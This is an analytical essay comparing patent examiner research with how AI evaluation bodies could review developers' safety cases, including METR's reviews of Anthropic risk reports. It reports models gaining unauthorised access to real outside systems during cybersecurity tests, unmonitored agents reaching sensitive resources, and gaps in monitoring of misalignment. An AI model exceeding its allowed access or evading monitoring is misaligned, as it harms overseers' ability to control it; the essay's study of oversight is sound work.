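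Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* also found large differences between individual examiners, using ordinary applications. They counted how many earlier patents an examiner adds to the prior art listed on a new patent, a rough measure of how hard the examiner searched. The art unit alone explains about 18 percent of the variation in that number. The art unit and the examiner's identity together explain about 53 percent, after adjusting for the large number of examiners.

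A small proportion of examiners also issue a large share of the patents. In *Bigger and Better Patent Examiner Statistics*, Tu reports that in one technology centre with more than 1,700 examiners, about 200 senior examiners issued over half of the patents, while about 300 junior examiners together issued less than 0.35 percent. Tu counts patents per year, not the share of applications granted, so these figures reflect speed and caseload as well as leniency. They still mean that the habits of about an eighth of the examiners determined most of what the centre issued.

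### Why experienced examiners looked lenient

Lemley and Sampat tracked 9,960 applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008, 72 percent had become patents and about 1 percent were still pending. They used old staff directories to work out when each examiner had joined the office. The table shows their estimates, adjusted for differences between art units. The last two columns cover applications that the inventor also filed at the European Patent Office (EPO).

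| Examiner's experience | Grant rate | Patents granted without any rejection | Earlier patents added by the examiner | Grant rate if the EPO granted | Grant rate if the EPO rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 years | 66.3% | 10.5% | 6.6 | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| 2–4 years | 72.0% | 16.5% | 6.2 | 88.6% | 58.7% |
| 5–7 years | 77.3% | 21.6% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 71.0% |
| 8 years or more | 77.5% | 23.8% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 65.4% |

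Experienced examiners granted about 11 percentage points more applications than the newest ones, and added fewer citations to earlier patents. The European results are the most worrying. Examiners at every experience level granted nearly all the applications that the European Patent Office (EPO) had granted, but the experienced ones granted many more of those it had rejected. Only 869 applications were in the rejected group, so the 12-point gap between the most and least experienced examiners could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 points. Lemley and Sampat also warn against treating the EPO as a gold standard, since critics say it is too lax as well.

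They concluded that senior examiners were doing less work rather than judging better. Part of their argument was that a patent granted without any rejection involves no negotiation over the claims. Later research by deGrazia and colleagues on examiner's amendments undermines this point, because an examiner can negotiate a correction and then allow the application without rejecting it. Such amendments don't explain the European results as easily.

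Lemley and Sampat found little support for two simpler explanations of why experienced examiners grant more patents. One is that supervisors gave them the better applications. About two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors described no such practice, and most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. The other is that strict examiners quit early and left the lenient ones behind. But examiners who left by the end of 2006 had granted patents at almost exactly the same rate as equally experienced colleagues who stayed.

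The remaining explanations were less time per application, lighter supervision and outdated knowledge. One month of applications couldn't separate them because experience, rank and year of hiring all changed together. An examiner with eight years' experience in 2001 had joined by 1993. Lemley and Sampat estimate that 91 percent of examiners with that much experience could sign decisions alone, and examiners of that rank had far fewer hours per application than beginners.

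Frakes and Wasserman could separate these effects because they followed the same people for a decade and knew each person's grade. But year of hiring plus years of experience always equals the calendar year, and data alone cannot separate the three effects, so they assumed that examiners in the same two-year band of experience behave alike. Other ways of drawing the bands gave the same pattern.

Among examiners of the same grade, grant rates rise and then fall with experience. They are 7 to 8 percentage points higher after two to seven years than in the first two years, but the difference shrinks to 4.5 points after ten or eleven years and disappears after fourteen. Grant rates also eventually fall the longer an examiner stays in one grade. Frakes and Wasserman attribute the steady rise in the older study to promotions, which reduce the hours allowed per application, and to the office's hiring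 of more lenient examiners in the 1990s.

Lemley and Sampat's finding still holds as a description, since an applicant in 2001 did have better odds with a veteran. But the revised finding is that experience itself does not make reviewers lenient, which removes a reason for an AI evaluation body to replace its staff every few years. It also gives some hope that people who stay in the job with the same hours become better at finding grounds for refusal. The evidence for that is a falling grant rate, however, which can also mean that an examiner refuses more good applications.

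New patent examiners are strict, but an AI evaluation body shouldn't assume its newcomers will be too. Tu argues that junior examiners reject when in doubt because their superiors look harder at a wrongful approval than at a wrongful rejection. A newcomer who doesn't understand part of an AI safety case may have no objection to raise, and under today's rules the model then stays on sale.

### What examiners learn in their first year

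Some of the veteran examiners who were lenient in 2001 had learned the job when the patent office was lenient. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) used 1.4 million applications to test whether the year examiners are hired permanently affects their decisions. Between 2002 and 2012, examiners hired in 1993 granted 84 percent of the applications they decided, while those hired in 2010 granted 45 percent. Much of that gap has other causes, such as grade, experience, technology and the year of the decision. After adjusting for these, the grant rate of examiners hired in the late 2000s was still about 11 percentage points lower than that of examiners hired in 1993.

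The pattern follows changes in the office's attitude. In the 1990s the office described its primary mission as helping "customers get patents". By 1996 it had cut its central quality review unit in half, and the unit sampled only 2 percent of allowed applications, although the office had determined that it needed to sample 4 percent for valid results. In 2003 and 2004 a new quality programme more than doubled the number of people whose main job was to check examiners' work. The president of the examiners' union later said that examiners became "fearful of allowing" applications. The 2003 hires were about 5 points stricter than the 2002 hires, and the 2004 hires were another 1.5 points stricter. Examiners hired in the 1990s also granted patents less often in those years, but still more often than their newer colleagues.

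Frakes and Wasserman give evidence against another possible explanation, that the office hired different kinds of people in different years. When jobs are scarce, for example, the office can attract more capable engineers, who may find more reasons to reject applications. Unemployment was falling from 2003 to 2008, so on this theory new examiners should have become more lenient, but they became stricter.

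Their best evidence comes from 2006, when the office hired 1,218 examiners and opened a training academy. About half of the new examiners took an eight-month course there, and the other half had the older two-week training before joining their art units. Which training examiners received depended on their field of technology, and the comparison adjusts for this. In the following years, examiners who took the long course had grant rates 2.3 percentage points lower than those who took the short one.

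Frakes and Wasserman think the longer course passed on the patent office's strict attitude at the time more thoroughly. But eight months of teaching may simply have made examiners better at finding grounds for rejection and writing them up. A long course in a lenient period would separate the two explanations, because it should raise the grant rate if Frakes and Wasserman are right. The office replaced the course in 2010, around the time its attitude softened, so their data don't allow a clean test. The difference matters a lot in practice, because if Frakes and Wasserman are right, training makes reviewers more alike but not necessarily more accurate.

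There are also limits to how consistent training can make reviewers. The year of hiring accounts for only about 20 percent of the lasting differences between examiners. The rest are differences between examiners hired in the same year, who joined in different circumstances or simply differ as individuals.

AI evaluation bodies are only a few years old. Most of their staff joined within a short period and learned the work from one another, so they may not notice an assumption they all share. At the patent office, strict and lenient generations of examiners work side by side, which at least makes the difference between them visible.

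Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second reader. Suppose each reviewer wrongly passes 20 percent of bad files. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, only 4 percent of bad files get past both. Now suppose half of each reviewer's mistakes come from something they all learned in the same course. Then 10 percent of bad files get past every reviewer, and about 11 percent get past any two. A second reader from another country's institute, or from a field such as aviation safety, would probably share fewer of the first reader's assumptions.

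### Specialists and misrouted files

Patent examiners often lack a background in what they examine. In a 2016 GAO survey, an estimated 42 percent said they always or often knew the relevant prior art from their education or earlier work. Examiners also learn a field on the job, so the others may still have known it. But 75 percent had received misclassified applications, and 76 percent said misclassification makes a thorough search harder.

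In October 2020, the office tried to improve how it matches applications to examiners with an algorithm that compares an application's classification symbols with those of the applications an examiner has handled before. In a 2023 survey by the office, examiners called the system "broken" and "completely wrong". The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the office had not designed or introduced it effectively. Such an algorithm can also reinforce its own mistakes, because a misrouted application becomes part of the record of the examiner who handles it and could lead the algorithm to send that examiner more applications like it.

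When an application is misclassified and sent to the wrong examiner, reassigning it takes so long that many examiners just examine it themselves. If it becomes a patent, it goes into the wrong part of the search system, where later examiners may not find it. In most of GAO's 2025 focus groups, examiners said that they have to teach themselves unfamiliar technologies. One said that CRISPR gene editing and mRNA technology were not prevalent when they earned their degree but are now important in their field. Another mostly examines cancer tests but now also receives applications that use AI in biology. Officials told GAO that they were exploring a new routing system and had started a lecture series on AI and other emerging technologies.

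Better matching would mean more specialisation, and examiners are already quite specialised. Cockburn and colleagues measured this by taking the share of an examiner's work in each of six broad fields, squaring the shares and adding them up. An examiner who works in only one field scores 1. The average was 0.75, which is about what an examiner would score with 85 percent of their work in one field and 15 percent in another.

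Righi and Simcoe, in *Patent examiner specialization*, found that examiners specialise even within art units, so supervisors do not hand out applications entirely at random. Assignment is mostly random within a narrow subclass of technology, but two examiners in one unit may work on different subclasses. Some of the gap between their grant rates can therefore come from the inventions rather than the examiners. Righi and Simcoe found no sign that certain examiners receive the more important inventions or the broader claims, which would have been a worse problem for the research. They also found that more specialised examiners grant fewer patents and narrow the claims more. Knowing a field may help specialists find grounds for rejection, but they may also work in fields where fewer inventions deserve a patent.

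Specialisation makes examiners harder to check. In many mechanical art units, one person has handled nearly all the applications in a class, so a supervisor has to learn the technology before reviewing that person's work. If such an examiner keeps citing the same old patents, those may be the right ones, or the examiner may have stopped looking further, and an outsider can hardly tell which. Sharing subclasses among several examiners makes checking easier but gives each examiner less depth.

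It also causes trouble when a technology is new. According to Cockburn and colleagues, the patent office may have "shoehorned" applications in a new field into existing art units until it set up a proper one. A few examiners with limited knowledge of the field would then have decided its first cases, while the standards for it were still being set.

### What a safety case demands of its reviewers

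An AI evaluation body with 20 files a year does not need a routing algorithm, but it can easily assign a new kind of argument to the wrong reviewers. Staff who run capability tests are the natural reviewers for an argument that a model is unable to cause harm. Arguments that safeguards hold, or that a model will not use its abilities for harm, depend on how the company trained the model and how it monitors the model. If the testers review these arguments because they are already on the staff, the body will repeat the mistake the patent office made with new technologies.

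Even an argument from inability, such as the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, draws on several fields, and hardly any reviewer could assess all of it well. A specialist in biological or computer attacks has to judge whether the capability red lines are in the right place. Someone who knows how to get the best performance out of a model has to judge whether the tests found its real limits. A statistician has to check the estimated probability of a disaster, and an engineer has to confirm that the tested model is the one the company will release.

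Some examiners told GAO they had the same difficulty with applications that combine several technologies, because no single examiner would know them all. The patent office still gives each of these applications to one person because it receives half a million applications a year. An AI evaluation body can assign a team to each file and consult outsiders on narrow questions, as the EU AI Office can with its panel of 60 experts. Patent examiners have asked for similar help from specialists they could consult when their supervisor is unavailable.

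A team can still miss a fault that lies between its members' subjects. The biologist may accept a red line, assuming that the tests would detect any model that came close to it, while the tester assumes that the red line leaves a wide margin. Both can do their own part correctly and still approve a flawed case. One person should therefore be responsible for the whole argument and know enough about each field to question the specialists.

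The body also has to decide whether its reviewers should specialise by developer or by subject. A reviewer who follows one developer for years learns its systems and can work faster, but colleagues have trouble checking that reviewer's judgement, as in the mechanical art units. Specialising by subject seems better, because a reviewer who checks the cybersecurity section of every developer's safety case can compare them and notice when one company's tests are weaker than the rest. With only 5 to 15 developers, one person could read all of those sections.

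### How far safety experts agree

Hiring experts helps less if they disagree about what good evidence looks like, and even good experts can disagree often. Suppose two experts review the same pairs of safety cases and each picks the stronger case in every pair. If each is right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about one pair in four.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. If the two experts share some mistakes, for instance because they trained together, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

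A body that plans to use an AI model as a second reviewer should test it on this kind of judgement rather than infer its ability from its programming results. The test also has to be long enough to rule out luck. On 100 pairs with known answers, a model that guessed would get at least 60 right about 3 percent of the time. If the body tried ten such models, at least one would do that well about 25 percent of the time.

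Experts will probably agree more about some parts of a safety case than about others. A safety case reports finished tests, and reviewers can check some of its claims by looking up or reproducing the result. If two reviewers disagree about such a claim, they can often settle it by repeating the test.

Reviewers may agree less on whether to approve a safety case than on which of two is stronger, because only approval requires a standard for what is good enough. Two experts could rank twenty safety cases in the same order and still disagree about ten of them, because one would pass the best five and the other the best fifteen. Patent examiners can use court decisions to determine what standard to apply. Until governments settle on risk thresholds, much of the disagreement between AI reviewers could come from differences in their standards, and more training in machine learning would not reduce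 it.

An evaluation body can measure how often its reviewers disagree by giving some safety cases to two teams that don't talk to each other until both have written down their verdicts. Final verdicts alone would provide too little data. If the teams disagreed on 5 of 20 cases in a year, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. Each team could therefore also record whether it accepts each step of the argument, which at 30 steps per case would give 600 comparisons a year. These would not be fully independent, but they would show whether the reviewers disagree about the facts, about the reasoning or only about how much risk to accept.

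## Evidence written or chosen by the applicant

Even a well-trained reviewer with enough time has to work from a file that the applicant wrote. The inventor of the lighted fishing lure knows which older lures inspired it and which prototypes failed, while the examiner knows only what is in the application and what a search finds. The inventor also chooses what goes into the application and can include more than the examiner has time to read.

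Being able to ask questions helps a reviewer who knows less than the applicant. It helps less when the applicant has submitted evidence selectively, because the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. A right to see the underlying records is more useful in that case, but a body that demands every record may give its reviewers more than they can read.

### The duty of candour

US patent law deals with the applicant's extra knowledge mainly through the duty of candour, which applicants normally meet by filing an information disclosure statement. Lemley and Sampat (2008) note in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* that the duty covers only the prior art applicants already know of, and that they don't have to search for more. An applicant that never searches has little to disclose, so the duty works best on applicants who were already careful.

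A patent can become unenforceable if the applicant failed to disclose something relevant, so companies accused of infringement look for omissions. They allege improper disclosure in 40 percent of patent cases, according to *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants*, an ACC Docket article for company lawyers. Listing an irrelevant document carries no such risk. If a company knows of 200 documents that might matter and a lawyer needs ten minutes to judge each one, sorting them takes 33 hours, which is more than the average examiner gets for the whole application. Listing all 200 takes almost no time and is safer. Patent office officials similarly told GAO that applicants submit long statements because they are afraid of seeming to hide something.

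Because the rule punishes omission much more than excess, even honest applicants will overload the examiner. An AI evaluation body that penalises developers for leaving things out should expect the same. It could ask for a complete archive and a list of the ten or twenty items the developer considers most damaging to its own case.

### What examiners do with the applicant's documents

For *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2013), Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat studied the examination records of more than a thousand cases to see how examiners used the prior art that applicants had submitted. Examiners ignored almost all of it and relied almost exclusively on documents they had found themselves. This surprised the researchers, because the applicant's submission looks like "the most promising source of prior art" (quoted in the blog post *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted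 prior art?*, 2014).

Applicants may have written their claims to avoid the documents they submit, so an examiner who doesn't use those documents isn't necessarily careless. A lawyer who knows about an old patent on a fishing lure with a light in it will write the claims so that they don't cover that lure. When the lawyer lists the old patent, the examiner correctly finds no use for it. If this happens often, the duty of candour does some good before the examiner opens the file, and a study of rejections can't detect that benefit.

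The finding also matters in court, because US judges presume that a granted patent is valid, partly on the theory that the examiner has already weighed the evidence. If examiners ignore the applicant's list, an applicant can put a damaging document on it, get the patent, and later tell a judge that the office considered the document. Cotropia and colleagues see their results as a problem for this presumption. A developer could similarly send an AI evaluation body thousands of pages and then announce that the government has seen all the evidence.

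In 2024 the patent office ran its own tests in a research unit of 36 senior examiners. According to GAO, one group searched for prior art before reading the disclosure statement. A second group read the statement only after deciding whether the application deserved a patent. About 93 percent of the second group did not change their first office action after reading it.

The simplest explanation is that the statements contained little of use, or that the examiners' own searches had already found the best documents in them. But people also tend to defend decisions they have already made, and an examiner who changes a decision has to rewrite the office action. The 93 percent figure fits both explanations. If 7 percent of statements contain something important and examiners always act on it, 93 percent of decisions stay the same. About as many stay the same if 20 percent of statements contain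 something important but two out of three examiners who come across it keep their original decision.

To test the two explanations, the office could give the same applications to other examiners who read the statement at the start, and compare the rejections. If these examiners used the applicant's documents much more often, the original examiners were probably anchored on their first decision. Otherwise, the documents were probably uninformative.

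The result is also preliminary, and the groups were probably small. If the second group had 15 examiners, for example, 93 percent would mean 14 of them, and the true share could be anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 percent. Experienced examiners may also need the applicant's list less than beginners do. Even if the 93 percent figure is right, the remaining 7 percent would be about 37,000 applications a year, assuming every application came with a statement, and that is too many for the office to stop reading the statements.

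The order of reading matters for AI evaluation bodies too. A reviewer who starts with the safety case sees the risks as the developer describes them, but one who reaches a verdict before reading it may be reluctant to change their mind. Before they open the safety case, reviewers could instead write down which tests they would want to see and which results would worry them. This would give them their own standard for judging it without committing them to a verdict.

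### Whether applicants hide prior art

A long disclosure statement can still omit the most relevant document. In surveys from 2021 to 2023, patent examiners complained both that these statements were too long and that applicants did not adequately cite relevant material.

Lampe (2012), in *Strategic Citation*, used citation data to estimate that applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. The rate varied with the size of a company's patent portfolio and with signs that the patent was valuable. Companies were significantly less likely to withhold citations in chemical and drug patent applications. Lampe's estimate would mean that many applicants break the law.

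Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) reject this conclusion in *Strategic Citation*, a reassessment in the same journal. They argue that Lampe's design doesn't match the legal standards, the normal procedures for handling applications or the way courts identify strategic withholding. They also compiled more comprehensive data and found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

Much of the difficulty is working out what an applicant knew. Citation data can show that an examiner added a document the applicant had not listed, but not that the applicant remembered the document and thought it relevant. Even a citation in one of the same company's earlier patents doesn't prove this, because a large company has many inventors and may use several law firms, and a document that mattered for one invention can be irrelevant to the next.

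The reassessment is the better guide, so the figure of 21 to 33 percent shouldn't be quoted as the share of evidence that applicants conceal. But finding "no evidence" of concealment doesn't rule it out. If an applicant hides a document and the examiner doesn't find it, the document never appears among the patent's citations, so successful concealment is the hardest kind to detect with citation data.

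An AI evaluation body will have the same trouble proving intent. If a safety case leaves out a test, the developer may have hidden a bad result, considered the test irrelevant or never run it. A rule against deliberate withholding would require the body to prove which of these happened. The body could more easily enforce a rule that the developer must list every run of certain kinds of test from a fixed date, including runs that failed for technical reasons. A missing run would break that rule whatever the motive.

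### Long lists and late rewrites

In some of GAO's focus groups, examiners said that applicants submit large volumes of earlier patents because they know examiners may not have time to review them all. In the first phase of the 2024 tests, the 36 examiners filled in 236 surveys about disclosure statements. About 29 percent of applications with more than 100 listed references took less than an hour to review, and about 41 percent took three to four hours.

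An hour for 100 references leaves 36 seconds for each, enough to read a title and glance at a drawing. Sometimes a reference may need no more than that, for instance when the list contains several versions of the same patent. But three to four hours is up to a fifth of the time an average examiner has for the whole examination.

USPTO gives examiners some extra time to consider disclosure statements, but it changed the conditions for fiscal 2026. Examiners used to get an extra hour once they had considered ten or more pages of statements. They now get it only when there are at least 50 references, a threshold that USPTO says fits better with its fees for disclosure statements. For a list of 50, the hour comes to 72 seconds per reference, and examiners get no extra time for shorter lists. They can request more time, but examiners in GAO's focus groups said it is hard to get.

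Applicants can also create work when the examiner has few hours left for it. In a 2023 survey by the office, examiners described applicants who file initial claims so broad that they obscure the invention, and amend them heavily after the first office action. For example, the lure's inventor might first claim any fishing equipment that reacts to water, and describe the actual switch only after a rejection. Examiners believed that applicants do this to force the office to allow the patent.

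Officials acknowledged the practice but explained it more charitably. When a company files an application, it often doesn't know whether the invention will sell, so it spends little on the first claims. Once the commercial prospects are clear, it has a reason to pay for more thorough ones.

Both explanations are plausible, and data could help to separate them. If companies are waiting for the market, we would expect them to rewrite their claims most heavily when a product's prospects have changed since filing. If they are exploiting the examiner's hours, the amount of rewriting should depend more on which law firm handles the case. The new claims need the same work from the examiner whatever the motive, so the obvious remedy is to give examiners more hours when the claims have changed more.

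A developer may also have a good reason to revise a safety case late, such as a flaw that reviewers found. METR handled such a revision openly in May 2026. It had found that a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differed.

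An AI evaluation body could ask developers to mark every change to the argument and the model, and to name the earlier test results that each change affects. Reviewers would then not have to search a long document for new material. They would still have to check some unmarked parts, since a developer may not realise that a small change to the model has made an old result unreliable.

### What an AI developer controls

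A patent applicant controls the description of the invention, but the examiner can read the prior art without the applicant's help. An AI developer normally also decides how reviewers may use the model and what they learn about its tests.

METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on evidence from Anthropic and on background knowledge about earlier models. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and could see its reasoning, and it ran a small number of its own tests in that time. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

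The review of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month followed similar terms, with 10 business days of access and five test tasks. METR (2026) explained that it did not aim to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. Readers could easily assume that an outside evaluation includes such a check.

The developer also influences the test set-up. If it gives the model poor tools or vague instructions, a low score may reflect the test more than the model, and make the argument that the model is too incapable to be dangerous look stronger than it is. Developers can also be wrong about their own set-up. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access (Anthropic, *An alignment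 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). But a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A reviewer who had read only the description of the tests would have shared Anthropic's mistaken belief that the models were offline.

Choosing among results can mislead reviewers even if each result is genuine. If a model shows a dangerous ability in 70 percent of a test's runs, a developer who does five runs has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one that doesn't show it, and could report only that run. The EU's Code of Practice requires random samples, which guard against part of this problem. But if the model misbehaves in 1 percent of outputs, the required minimum of five samples per test has only about a 5 percent chance of including an example. A reviewer would need about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance. Random samples from the reported tests also don't help if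 the developer left out a whole test.

Framing is harder to regulate, because a sentence can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

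The public wording stated which side of the limit Anthropic was on, although the private version gave an uncertain estimate close to that limit. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the private version was not simply more alarming. A reviewer can reduce this problem by asking for the estimate and its range before reading the developer's conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in question posed low catastrophic risks, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

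### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the same report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section is close to a safety case. It makes eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

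*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The three METR researchers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They could read passages that the public could not, but they lacked the broader access to internal information that Anthropic later announced for evaluators. They were roughly like a patent examiner with a complete application but no search engine.

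Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor, just as an invention can deserve a patent even if the application describes it badly. But a body that makes decisions needs to know whether it is judging the conclusion or the argument. METR's answer supports approval if the question is whether the model is probably safe. If the question is whether the developer has shown that the model is safe, the body would have to refuse approval, or at least ask for a better argument.

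An approval that rests on the argument from inability should state the capability level at which it expires. Once models pass that level, the developer has to rely on the parts of its case that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

The public version of the report left out some examples that had led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these examples, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit those gaps. But the omission made the public case look stronger than the private one. In an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. This seems a useful routine, because a reviewer with both versions can report whether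 the cuts changed the overall picture.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions during publication. This counts in Anthropic's favour, as does the harshness of the published text. But a veto can affect what the public learns even if the company rarely uses it, because readers never see a blocked review, and reviewers may soften their wording to avoid a dispute.

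In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff members company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

Giving evaluators more access does not guarantee that the public sees more. For a study published in November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw the private risk report and extensive other internal data. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares three of these arrangements.

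| METR's assessment in 2026 | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence |

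Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk the study examined. METR had also kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

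Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it explicitly notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. How much a developer redacts may depend on the subject, and research methods are probably among the things it least wants competitors to read about.

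### Evidence that exists only inside the company

Patent examiners can ignore most of the applicant's documents because they can search the prior art themselves. *Prior Art in the District Court*, a law review article on the documents judges rely on to invalidate patents, found that courts rarely relied on obscure prior art when they ruled that an invention was not new. An examiner could therefore probably have found much of the prior art those courts used. The results were less encouraging for inventions that courts ruled obvious.

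Patent examiners also can't find some relevant evidence by searching. For instance, a sale more than a year before filing can bar a US patent, but no database lists every product that a shop has sold. Such private evidence is a small part of an examiner's work, but it can be most of an AI reviewer's.

Patent examiners don't normally build and test an invention, but AI evaluators with access to a model can run it and produce new evidence. When a company argues that its model is incapable of causing a particular harm, independent tests can do much of what a prior art search does for a patent. They are less useful for checking claims about safeguards and monitoring inside the company. To find out whether staff responded to alarms, or how a model behaved during months of internal use, evaluators need the company's records.

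Sometimes the company doesn't know what its own records contain. To find the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its models could have had internet access, and identified three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts, which it discovered in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's need for the raw transcripts thus helped uncover an incident that questioning would not have revealed, since Anthropic would have answered honestly that it knew of three.

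Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these in a second scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Reading the flagged transcripts at one per minute would have taken one person about 96 working years. An evaluation body with full access to such records can't read them all, so it has to rely on automated searches.

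It then needs to know how much those searches miss. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 percent of the time. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. A reviewer could test the search by secretly adding a hundred artificial incidents to the records and counting how many the search finds. Repeating the search with a model from another developer would also be sensible, because if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct in its own transcripts, a second search with Claude may well overlook it too.

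Developers volunteer some unflattering evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses several problems from Anthropic's August report, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources. The commentary is favourable partly because thezvi presumes that Anthropic did not silently omit the worst. An outside reader can do little more than presume this, but a government reviewer with access to the records can check.

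Checking a developer's claims may also be the wrong job for evaluation bodies at present. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. A patent claim, by contrast, has fixed wording that an examiner can compare with an older document. Cotra proposes that outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the risks, gather evidence for or against them, and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies.

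This is a good argument against a body that only reviews what the developer submits. It is a weaker argument against safety cases, because a reviewer can send back a claim that is too vague to test and ask for a precise one, as examiners do with unclear patent claims. An evaluation body probably needs to do its own investigations as well as review the developer's document, so review cannot take up all of its staff's time.

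Publication is harder for a government body than for a scientist, because developers will resist handing over secrets that may end up in a public report. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. If the body promised confidentiality, it could see more, but outsiders couldn't tell a careful review from a friendly one. In that case, a second institute, perhaps from another country, could read the same unredacted evidence and publish at least whether it agrees.

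## What it costs a reviewer to say no

Rejecting a flawed file usually takes a reviewer more work than approving it. A patent examiner has to argue for a refusal, may have to defend it on appeal, and may see the same application again a few months later. A grant requires none of this, so examiners who are short of time or unsure tend to err by granting.

### Why doubt turns into a patent

US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to show otherwise to refuse it. Suppose an examiner has 100 applications, and 50 of them deserve a patent. With enough time, the examiner finds a disqualifying document for each of the other 50. With less time, the examiner finds only 30 of those documents and grants 70 patents, 20 of them wrongly, but refuses no application that deserved one.

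Examiners in a hurry could also err the other way, by writing vague rejections. In their study of examination time, Frakes and Wasserman don't expect this to happen much, for three reasons. An allowance needs essentially no justification, so even a poor rejection takes longer to write. A poor rejection also doesn't get rid of the application, because the examiner still has to deal with the applicant's response. And it may get the examiner into trouble if a supervisor checks the work or the applicant appeals.

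This reasoning applies less to junior examiners. Tu argued that they have to defend grants rather than refusals, because their superiors look harder at wrongful approvals. An office can therefore make it easier or harder for examiners to refuse by changing what their supervisors check.

Some evidence also suggests that wrongful refusals are common. Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues (2024), in *Patent Quality in the United States*, argue that examiners reject good patents more often than they grant bad ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent* (2025), an audit of applications that build on earlier ones, describes 23 office actions with errors that supervisors had left uncorrected. They included 15 incorrect rejections and 10 cases in which the office issued a patent despite a missed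 rejection. The sample is too small and selective to give a ratio for the whole office, and because most applications receive at least one rejection, examiners have more chances to reject wrongly.

None of this contradicts the argument about time pressure, which predicts how errors shift when pressure rises, not which kind of error is more common overall. An office could refuse many good applications for other reasons and still grant more bad ones whenever it cuts examiners' hours.

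### Appeals that only one side can bring

A refused applicant can appeal to the patent office's own tribunal and then to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. When the office grants a patent, there is no losing party to appeal at that stage. Ouellette (2011) reports in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?* that the tribunal received 12,380 appeals from refused applicants in fiscal 2010. At most 96 of its other cases that year could have been appeals against granted patents.

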